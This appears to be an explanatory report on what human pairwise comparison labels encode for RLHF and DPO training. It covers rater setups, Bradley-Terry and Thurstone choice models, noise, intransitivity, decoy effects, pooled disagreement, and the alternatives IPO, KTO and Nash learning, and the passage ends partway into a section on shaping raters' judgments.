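# What human pairwise judgments encode: the psychology behind the comparison data used in RLHF and DPO

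## From a rater's choice to a trained model

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but its developers have little control over which of the many plausible continuations a user will get. So they train it further, partly on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they chose. The older procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is simpler. Image generators learn from choices between pictures in much the same way.

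RLHF and DPO both start from the comparison label, which records which of two outputs to the same prompt a person chose. Research papers call that person an annotator, a labeler or an evaluator, and this report uses "rater" for all of them. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, and because judging an answer is easier than producing one. Lambert emphasizes the second reason in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, arguing that people can tell which of two answers is better well before they could write it themselves. How far that holds depends on what happens in the rater's mind during the choice.

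### One comparison

The same lecture gives a good example of a comparison in which neither answer is right or wrong. Two leading models of February 2025 answered the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One poem uses regular rhyming couplets to describe a fish that finds new joys in its bowl every day. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory, so that each lap of the bowl feels new.

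A rater who receives this pair sees the prompt, the two poems and a row of buttons. The rater has already read instructions about what "better" means, which vary a good deal. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked raters to converse with a model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. They mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In a separate part of the project, they asked raters to try to provoke bad behavior and to pick the more harmful reply.

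OpenAI gave its raters more guidance when it built InstructGPT, an early family of models trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an onboarding process, detailed written instructions for each task and a shared chat room where researchers answered raters' questions.

The rater reads both poems, or one and part of the other, and clicks on the preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where they write the dataset as a list of triples, each made up of the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the dispreferred answer y_l. A triple doesn't record how long the rater took, whether they hesitated, how confident they were or why they chose that answer.

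Some interfaces collect more than this. Anthropic's early interface had room for notes and used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. But according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers reduced the scale to a binary signal before training the reward model. OpenAI's raters also gave every answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. The formula OpenAI used to learn from the comparisons has no term for these scores or faults.

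Whether a rater can decline to choose also depends on the form. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a rater who finds the poems equally good must still lean one way. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, offers a "tie" button. OpenAI's interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

### Who the raters are

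For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They chose people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot potentially harmful outputs. These raters agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. A second group, hired through the same vendors but without the screening, agreed on 77.3 percent. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so there was a real common signal in the judgments. Still, two trained raters given the same pair and the same instructions disagreed about a quarter of the time.

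Most of the prompts in that project came from OpenAI's customers, so the rater had to infer what a stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the rater could get this wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies to questions they had written themselves, so they didn't have to guess the intent. But Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may reward a reply for agreeing with them.

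Developers now buy much of this work from professional workforces. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks, with a good part of the early batches discarded for poor quality. Some datasets record more than the rater's choice. HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, pairs each comparison with a free-text rationale from a professional annotator.

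Ordinary users also act as raters when ChatGPT occasionally shows them two responses to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) explain in *Users as Annotators* that users know their own question, and often its subject, better than any hired rater, but have no obligation to choose carefully. An employer can check hired raters' work by including test questions with known answers or asking for the same judgment twice. A chat service can do neither, because it does not control what users ask.

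Cai and Li propose a simple model of the result. Let p be the probability that a fully attentive person would prefer answer A, and give each user an attentiveness η (eta) between 0 and 1. The user then picks A with probability

1/2 + η · (p − 1/2).

At η = 1 the user behaves like the attentive person, and at η = 0 the user chooses at random. If p is 0.7 and η is 0.5, the user picks A 60 percent of the time. η is estimated by having a stronger and a weaker model each write one of the two answers, then measuring how often each user favors the stronger model's answer. Only labels from users who appear attentive are then used for training.

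### From labels to scores

A pile of choices does not yet say how good any answer is. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a score r and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

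The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability, and a gap of zero gives one half. Suppose the poem in couplets has a score of 1.2 and the other poem 0.4. The gap is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will choose the couplets about 69 times in 100. Only the gap enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding ten points to both would not change the prediction.

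Nobody observes these scores, so RLHF estimates them with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry rule. For one comparison label the quantity to minimize, the loss, is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

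In the goldfish case, the couplets score 1.2 and the other poem scores 0.4, so the loss is 0.37 for a label that favors the couplets and 1.17 for one that favors the other poem. Each label also changes the gap between the scores, and less probable labels change it more. A choice of the couplets widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.31, while a choice of the other poem narrows it with a gradient of magnitude 0.69. If 69 of 100 raters choose the couplets, the gradients cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8. Raters never state how large a score difference should be, so its size comes from how consistently they choose.

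In practice, a pair seldom gets a hundred raters, and the network has to generalize from single choices on many different prompts. The labels are also not all independent. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had a rater rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split the ranking into pairs, which gives 6 comparison labels for four answers and 36 for nine. A rater who misread one prompt could therefore affect all 36 labels. Labels from the same ranking were so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the labels together, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit.

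In the last step of RLHF, the reward model takes the place of the human raters. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version, and the developers set the penalty's strength, β. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels.

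### The same label in DPO

DPO removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the last step of RLHF: for any reward r, the language model π that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

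r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is prohibitively expensive, since there are so many possible answers. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between their scores. The term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss produces the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

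DPO replaces the two scores with two log-probability ratios, each measuring how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. If training has raised the log-probability of the couplets by 5 and lowered that of the other poem by 3, the ratios differ by 8. Multiplying this difference by a β of 0.1 gives 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the couplets is again 0.69.

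DPO changes what training adjusts, but it interprets labels the same way RLHF does. Both methods treat a label as one noisy observation of a score difference, and the less probable the label was, the larger the update it produces. Switching from one method to the other therefore won't fix any flaws in that interpretation of human choice.

### Where human comparisons are still in use

Since 2022, programs and language models have replaced human raters for part of this work. For mathematics and code, developers can often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs tests. Language models also now produce many comparison labels. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels went into their latest models.

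People still supply some of the comparisons, though, mostly for tasks where answers are hardest to check. Lambert says in his 2026 lecture that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, likewise observe that most tasks lack the rule-based rewards available for mathematics and code. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, still call collecting human labels a key bottleneck. Because generating answers costs less than having people judge them, they propose generating many answers and sending raters only the most informative pairs.

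Human choices also help train automatic judges. *RightDiff* (2026) trains such a judge on comparisons from a pool of about 109,000 pairs. The pool includes HelpSteer3, and the researchers use a held-out part of HelpSteer3 to evaluate how the judge reaches its verdicts. Other pairs in the pool look the same in the training file, but no rater compared the two versions. Instead, the people who made these pairs planted bugs in working programs and marked the intact version as preferred.

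Evaluation relies more openly on human judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tests reward models on several benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, that take the majority vote of human raters as the correct answer. One writing benchmark uses a single person's judgment for each item. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses three non-expert raters as a check alongside four model judges. The raters compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after training, without knowing which was which. Companies also pay for comparison tests. Lambert notes that Arena reached an annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell them.

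All of these uses depend on what we can infer from a choice about the person who made it, which is often less than it seems. For example, a user might pick the answer of the newer of two models 60 percent of the time. Under the model that Cai and Li propose, the user may be fully attentive and the newer model only slightly better, or the newer model may be better every time and the user barely attentive, with an attentiveness of 0.2. Both cases predict the same labels, so Cai and Li need outside information about the models to tell them apart.

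Their model also allows for only one human failing, inattention. The rater who chose the couplets may have compared the poems line by line, glanced at the shape of the verses, guessed because it was late and the poems seemed equal, or thought the request was for a nursery rhyme. Each case leaves the same triple in the dataset, and the loss adjusts the scores in the same way. How often does each case happen, and what does a model learn from the mixture?

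## What the training formulas assume about the rater

Between the 1920s and the 1970s, psychologists, statisticians and economists developed the idea that a rater's choice is a noisy reading of a score difference. They used it to study handwriting, roast pork and commuting, among other things. Some meant it to describe what happens in a person's mind, while others only needed a convenient way to analyze counts. Anyone who trains a model with the formula today makes the same assumptions about people, usually without the checks that earlier users recommended.

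### Where the formula came from

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began with the fact that one person who compares the same two samples on different occasions will not always give the same verdict. He supposed that each sample produces a reaction in the observer and that the reaction varies from one occasion to the next. He declined to say whether this "discriminal process" was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The most common reaction fixes the sample's place on a scale, and the spread around it measures how ambiguous the sample is. On any one occasion, the observer picks the sample that produces the stronger reaction. It follows that

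S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √( d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂ ).

S₁ and S₂ are the two samples' positions on the scale, d₁ and d₂ are the spreads of the reactions to each sample, and r is the correlation between the two reactions in a single judgment. The number x₁₂ is the share of choices that went to the first sample, converted to standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

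This equation has too many unknowns for practical use, so Thurstone listed five cases with increasingly strong simplifications. The simplest, Case V, assumes that every sample has the same spread and that the correlation is zero. The distance is then 1.41 times x₁₂. If raters choose the goldfish couplets 69 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.50 and the two poems lie about 0.70 spreads apart. Thurstone thought Case V might do for rough measurement but warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. He also called the scale "at best an artificial construct". In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he pointed out that such judgments have no objective standard of correctness, so the proportions only measure how many judgments were alike.

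Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry made no claims about the mind. Bradley had come to the subject through taste tests, where people can compare two samples more easily than they can score many. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) describes the 1952 model as a "heuristic extension" of the binomial distribution, the standard model for repeated yes-or-no trials. Each item has a positive worth w, and the chance of choosing item 1 over item 2 is w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). If the two poems have worths e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 and e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, the chance is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69 again, because this is the logistic rule in different notation. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 for chess results, which involve no rater. Bradley notes that the model gives nearly the same answers as Thurstone's Case V.

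R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 from a principle of consistency. His choice axiom says that, in a set of any size, the ratio between the chance of choosing A and the chance of choosing B stays the same whatever the other options are. It follows that each option has a worth, and that the probability of choosing it equals its share of the total worth in the set. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. The axiom describes a pattern in choices without specifying the mental process that produces it. Luce suggested in 1977 that its greatest strength might be as a standard of rationality for choices that involve chance.

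Economists rewrote the idea as random utility. A person's utility for an option is a systematic part plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. That distribution is popular mainly because it makes the algebra easy. Daniel McFadden, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. Thurstone's randomness began with one observer who wavers, while McFadden's began with a population whose tastes differ, so that a change in cost leads some people to switch alternatives. A figure of 69 percent could therefore describe a single rater who would choose the couplets 69 times in 100, or a hundred raters with settled tastes, 69 of whom always choose them.

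AI researchers use the same chooser in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a person's goals from behavior. If they assumed perfect rationality, a single slip by the person would rule out the correct goal. So they assume that the person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(u/s), where u is the option's utility and s, the temperature, sets how often the person errs. They call this person "Boltzmann-rational" because Ludwig Boltzmann used the same expression for the energies of molecules. The temperature combines every source of error into one number without explaining any of them. Lambert finds it odd that RLHF practice makes so little use of inverse reinforcement learning, given how close the two ideas are.

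### One fixed value for each answer

A reward model gives each response a score, so its developers assume that the rater already had a value for each response and that the question only revealed it. Psychologists have good evidence that people often form a preference while answering the question. For example, a rater who has never thought about goldfish poems might compare two of them and judge them by rhyme only because one rhymes so regularly.

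The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that one utility function can represent a person's preferences over gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to rank any two options (completeness), prefer A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C (transitivity), have preferences that don't jump abruptly (continuity), and keep the same preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third one (independence). Lambert argues that essentially none of this holds for RLHF data, because preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing and cover many qualities at once. He gives no measurements from raters to support this claim, but research on other kinds of choice has found exceptions to each condition.

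The single score also has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. Suppose one answer to a medical question is accurate but cold, a second is warm but slightly wrong, and a third has a clear table. A rater may compare the first two on accuracy but judge any pair that includes the third by the table. Bradley saw something like this in consumer tests. In his experience, the 1952 model usually fit well, and when it didn't, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

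Bradley could check how well the Bradley-Terry model fit his data because the data contained repeated judgments of each pair. With nine answers, each of the 36 pairs could have its own choice probability, but the model has to reproduce all 36 with eight free numbers. Bradley tested the model's fit on 372 taste-test comparisons among four versions of a product, and it passed easily. A developer with one judgment per pair cannot run the same test, because a single choice gives very little information about that pair's probability.

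Only the gap between the scores counts, so two awful poems at −5.0 and −5.8 get the same 69 percent as the goldfish pair. A real rater who faces two useless answers may stop caring and click at random. If both answers contain dangerous advice, the label still counts in favor of the less dangerous one. The model also assumes that gaps add up. If raters choose A over B and B over C 69 percent of the time each, the two gaps of 0.8 make 1.6, and the model predicts 83 percent for A over C before anyone has compared them.

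Thurstone saw that the two reactions in a comparison can affect each other. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which does little harm. But an unusually good sample can make the other look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting. The order of the samples can also matter, and Bradley mentions a 1952 analysis by the statistician Henry Scheffé that accounts for it. The standard reward-model loss has no term for the position of each answer.

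### How large is the noise?

Suppose a rater's real utilities are u_A and u_B and the noise has scale s. Then

P(A over B) = σ( (u_A − u_B) / s ).

If a rater has a utility gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1, the chance of choosing A is σ(1), about 0.73. The chance is the same for a rater with a gap of 2 and a scale of 2. The second rater's preference is twice as strong, but their judgments are twice as noisy, so we can't tell the two raters apart from their comparison labels, however many we collect. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes the same point about logistic choice models in general. Analysts usually set the scale to 1, and he reminds them that it still matters when they apply the model to a particular situation.

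If every rater had the same noise on every pair, the convention would be harmless. All the scores would be too large or too small by one common factor, and developers could correct for it by adjusting β, the strength of the penalty in the last step of RLHF. But a single β can't correct the scores if the noise varies. Suppose one prompt asks for an explanation of long division and another asks for a poem, and the better answer to each has a utility 1 higher than the worse. Flaws in the explanation are easy to see, so s is 0.25 and raters choose the better answer 98 percent of the time. For the poems, s is 2 and they choose the better one 62 percent of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 4 for the explanations and 0.5 for the poems.

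This affects the trained model because the last step of RLHF multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by exp(gap/β). When β is 1, that factor is about 55 for the explanations and 1.6 for the poems. The raters cared equally about both, but training changes the odds much more for the explanations, which they found easy to judge.

Variation among raters causes the same confusion. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the rater with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. If v is the utility difference and b the distance to the boundary, the chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is exactly the logistic rule. The distance to the boundary sets the noise scale, because a rater with a more distant boundary waits for more evidence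 and makes fewer mistakes. A cautious rater with a weak preference can therefore choose A as often as a hasty rater with a strong one, though response times could help to tell them apart. The paper's main analysis assumes the same boundary, and therefore the same noise scale, for every rater.

Careless clicking differs from a large noise scale s. When s is large, a rater will still choose the better answer almost every time if the difference in quality is big enough. But in Cai and Li's model, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses the better answer at most 75 percent of the time, however good it is, so a Bradley-Terry fit to that user's choices will never show a gap above 1.1.

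### Cycles and decoys

If every answer has one score, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must, noise aside, prefer A to C. Amos Tversky looked for exceptions in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He showed people pairs of gambles drawn as wheels, with a shaded sector for the chance of winning and the prize written in figures. The five gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Neighboring wheels looked almost the same, so participants tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chance was obvious and they tended to choose the better chance, which made their preferences circular.

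Tversky picked the eight participants in the main experiment from a group of 18 because they had already leaned toward this pattern. His results show that some people make circular choices fairly reliably, but not how many people do. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that most such data are also consistent with preferences that are transitive at any moment but change from moment to moment.

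A rater could behave like Tversky's participants when each answer in a series is slightly fuller and slightly less accurate than the one before. The rater would miss the small loss of accuracy between neighbors and pick the fuller answer, but would notice the errors when comparing the last answer with the first, and pick the first. Such a loop could not have appeared within one prompt in InstructGPT's data, because the raters ranked all the answers together, and pairs taken from a single ranking are always transitive.

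Ranking several answers adds the assumption that a rater's preference between any two does not depend on the others on the screen. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on neural models of choice, lists three well-known exceptions. An option gains appeal when a clearly worse version of it is present (the decoy or attraction effect). A middling option gains appeal when it sits between extreme ones (the compromise effect), and an option loses appeal when something similar competes with it (the similarity effect).

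The attraction effect could arise when a rater is torn between a long, thorough answer and a short one that leaves things out. Suppose a third answer is as long as the first but less thorough. It is plainly worse than the first but not plainly worse than the short one, so its presence gives the rater a reason to rank the first answer on top. The researchers would then extract the label "long over short", and the dataset would not show that the third answer had helped to produce it.

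The similarity effect is a particular problem for Luce's axiom. In the standard example, a traveler takes the train half the time and the bus half the time. If the company adds a second, nearly identical bus, the axiom implies that the train's share falls to a third, although a real traveler would probably still take it half the time. Image generators often show four pictures and let the user pick one. When three of them are near-duplicates, they split the votes of everyone who likes that type of picture, so the fourth looks better than it is. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) extends Luce's model to deal with such problems.

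It is uncertain how strongly decoys affect raters of text. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found the attraction effect when they described options with numbers, such as a price and a quality score. The effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Reading an answer is probably closer to trying a product than to reading a price list. Raters now usually see only two answers, so there is no third one to act as a decoy.

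### Raters who want different things

Finally, a single reward model gives all raters one shared utility. Bradley repeats a 1952 example in which this goes wrong. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. In the pooled data the first diet won 8 of 20, and a statistical test showed no sign that diet mattered, because the judges' opposite preferences largely canceled out. Thurstone had also seen this danger, and considered it safe to pool observers "if the group is not split in some curious way".

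Disagreement can do worse than cancel. Suppose 60 percent of raters favor answer A by a utility gap of 2 and 40 percent favor answer B by a gap of 5, all with a noise scale of 1. The first group chooses A with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and the second with probability σ(−5), about 0.007. The pooled chance of choosing A is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.53.

A reward model fitted to these choices gives A a reward about 0.12 higher than B's, even though B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. The strength of the minority's preference has almost no effect because a rater who already chooses B 99 percent of the time can hardly choose it more often.

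Whether B should win is a moral question as well as a statistical one. Someone who believes in majority rule will be content with A. To prefer B, we must accept that one person's 5 is comparable with another person's 2. Echenique and colleagues accept this, drawing on voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness, and d'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977 that averaging becomes possible once we can compare strengths of preference between people. As the example shows, a developer who wants the average can't get it from choices alone.

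Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out in 2024 what a pooled reward model converges to instead. Echenique and colleagues describe it as an aggregate in the style of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. Bradley's chapter helps explain why. For a given set of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit depends only on each item's total wins. If raters compare every pair equally often, the item with more wins always gets the higher score.

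As a result, adding a third answer, C, can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the 60 percent group puts C 4 below B and 6 below A, while the 40 percent group puts it 2 below B and 3 above A. A then beats C about 62 percent of the time, and B beats C about 94 percent of the time. Averaged over its two opponents, A wins 57 percent of its comparisons and B wins 71 percent, so B gets the higher score. The raters' views of A and B haven't changed, but the order of the two in the reward model depends on which other answers the developers collected.

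Echenique and colleagues simulated mixed populations and reanalyzed an experiment on choices between money now and more money later. In both cases, more data improved the estimate from choices alone only up to a point, after which a fixed error remained. Neither test involved people judging text, so the size of that error in a real preference dataset is unknown.

### Three alternatives to the Bradley-Terry rater

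Researchers have proposed training methods that give up some of these assumptions. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, gives up the logistic link between utility and choice. Under that link, unanimous choices imply an infinite gap. A rise from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.04 to the gap, while a rise from 99 to 100 percent adds an unlimited amount, so a few unanimous labels can pull DPO very far from its starting model. IPO works with the choice probability itself, and each percentage point counts the same. Its loss is

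L = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²,

where h is the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the DPO loss and τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the target for h is 5. If raters are unanimous, training stops at 5. If 69 percent choose A, the two kinds of label pull in opposite directions and h settles at 5 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 1.9, compared with 8 for DPO.

IPO does not assume that a hidden utility produced a rater's choices, so the rater's preferences can be circular. But it still gives each answer one number, roughly its win rate against a fixed set of other answers, and treats all raters as a single rater. Echenique and colleagues classify IPO, like DPO, as a method that keeps a single reward.

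Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does without comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it in 2024 for data in which each answer carries only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They took its form from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people evaluate gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, they respond less and less to each further dollar in either direction, and a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. KTO gives an answer the value

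λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) for a thumbs-up, or λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) for a thumbs-down.

Here r is the log-probability ratio from DPO and z₀ is the reference point. The S-shape of σ reproduces people's diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses, and the weights λ_D and λ_U can represent loss aversion.

There is little reason to think this describes a person reading text. Kahneman and Tversky's participants knew the sums and probabilities, and considered what they themselves might win or lose. A rater doesn't win or lose anything based on how good a poem is. KTO's reference point measures how far the model has moved on average from its starting version, which the rater never sees. The developer sets the two weights, often to equal values, which removes loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people probably value text differently from money. KTO may still train good models,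 but that would be evidence that the loss function works, not that its psychological assumptions are right. KTO also still gives each answer a single reward, shared by all raters.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, departs furthest from Bradley-Terry. Its preference model takes both answers as input and predicts the chance that a rater would choose the first, without scoring each answer separately. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it wrongly predicts 50 percent for every pair. A pairwise preference model can represent all three 70 percent preferences.

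Without scores to maximize, training looks for a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time. In this example, that means giving each answer a third of the time. (In practice, a penalty also keeps the model near its starting version.) Nash learning thus drops the single number, transitivity, and the rule that only differences matter, but it still averages all raters' choices first. With the 60 and 40 percent groups, A wins 53 percent of the time, so without the penalty the model would always answer A. Gölz and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Echenique and colleagues, found that Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee on average utility among methods that learn from choices. But the labels still don't record how strongly the minority prefers its answer, and no loss function can recover that.

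### Can a wrong model still rank well?

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can grant most of this and reply that developers only need the better answer to get the higher score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) makes a version of this argument, and treats Bradley-Terry as one of several ways to get the order right. If the chance of choosing A rises with the utility gap along a curve that isn't logistic, the fitted scores will be off, but with enough balanced data their order will be right. The near-agreement between Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic one supports this, as does Bradley's long experience of good fits in food tests.

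Some uses need only the order of the scores. For example, a developer can have the model write sixteen answers and keep the one with the highest score. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change which answer scores highest.

Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the reward gaps, through exp(gap/β), so a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still train the language model too hard on some prompts and too little on others. The defense also depends on raters broadly agreeing. In the example with the 60 and 40 percent groups, the order was wrong as a ranking by average utility, and it changed when C was added. The defense is therefore strongest when raters have fairly similar standards, and weakest on questions of taste and value that divide the public.

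The training formulas also assume that all the raters were answering the same question. The first requirement of Thurstone's method is to specify the attribute people are to compare, such as weight, grayness or excellence. "Better" is less specific than "heavier," so two raters who choose different poems about a goldfish may have the same tastes but different ideas of what the request was for.

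## What raters take themselves to be judging

When raters compare behavior instead of text, researchers can measure how much it matters how raters interpret the question. In this older use of RLHF, a rater watches two short clips of a simulated robot or vehicle and picks the better one. "Better" can refer to what happened in the clip or to how well the agent acted, given its options. For example, someone may be glad that a stranger won the lottery and still think buying the ticket was a mistake.

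### Good outcomes and good decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, wrote a formula for each reading. They assume that the agent earns or loses some reward at every step. The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards inside it. Regret is the amount by which the agent fell short of the best it could have done. If chance plays no part,

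regret = V(start) − [ partial return + V(end) ],

where V(start) is the most reward the agent could still earn from the position where the clip begins, and V(end) is the same for the position where it ends.

Suppose a delivery van starts five moves from its destination. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which ends the trip and gives 50, so the best possible total is 50 − 4 = 46. In one clip, the van drives three moves straight toward the destination. Its partial return is −3 and it can still get at most 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. In the other clip, the van drives three moves the wrong way and picks up two coins worth 1 each. Its partial return is −1, but it is now eight moves away and can get at most 43 more, so its regret is 46 − (−1 + 43) = 4.

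With these numbers, the logistic rule predicts that 88 percent of raters will choose the coins if they judge by partial return, but 98 percent will choose the direct route if they judge by regret. According to Knox and colleagues, nearly all earlier work on learning from such clips assumed partial return.

To find out which formula describes people's choices better, they built a delivery game and taught its rewards to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants practiced driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers dropped anyone who misunderstood the game or preferred crashing into a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored the formulas by average loss, the same measure that developers use to train reward models. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. This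 means that regret assigned a typical choice a probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return and 50 percent for random guessing. Regret fits better, but it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that if a rater follows the regret formula, a developer with unlimited choices from that rater can always recover a reward function that leads to the same best behavior as the rater's own. The best behavior has zero regret, so clips of it rank highest and show which moves are best.

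If raters judge clips by partial return, we can't always tell from their choices which behavior is best. If we turn the cost of 1 per move into a bonus of 1 per move, the van should drive around forever and never arrive. But the change adds the same amount to every clip with the same number of moves, so the rater's choices between those clips stay the same. Risk causes a different failure. Suppose an even bet either pays a prize or costs 10. A rater who judges outcomes and never errs will rank winning above not betting, and not betting above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The bet is worth taking only if the prize is 11, but we can't tell from the rater's choices which prize is on offer.

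The formulas agree when raters compare two complete answers to one prompt, because both answers have the same starting point and nothing follows them. They can differ in a conversation, where a clarifying question achieves little by itself but may lead to a much better answer later. A rater who looks only at the immediate reply will prefer a confident guess, while one who considers where the conversation is going may prefer the question.

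### Changing the rater to fit the formula

Developers can also keep a formula and try to get raters to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In one experiment, they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, had them practice on example pairs with feedback, and then asked for 50 comparisons. In a variation, they taught the rule in the delivery game but asked for comparisons in an unfamiliar spaceship game.

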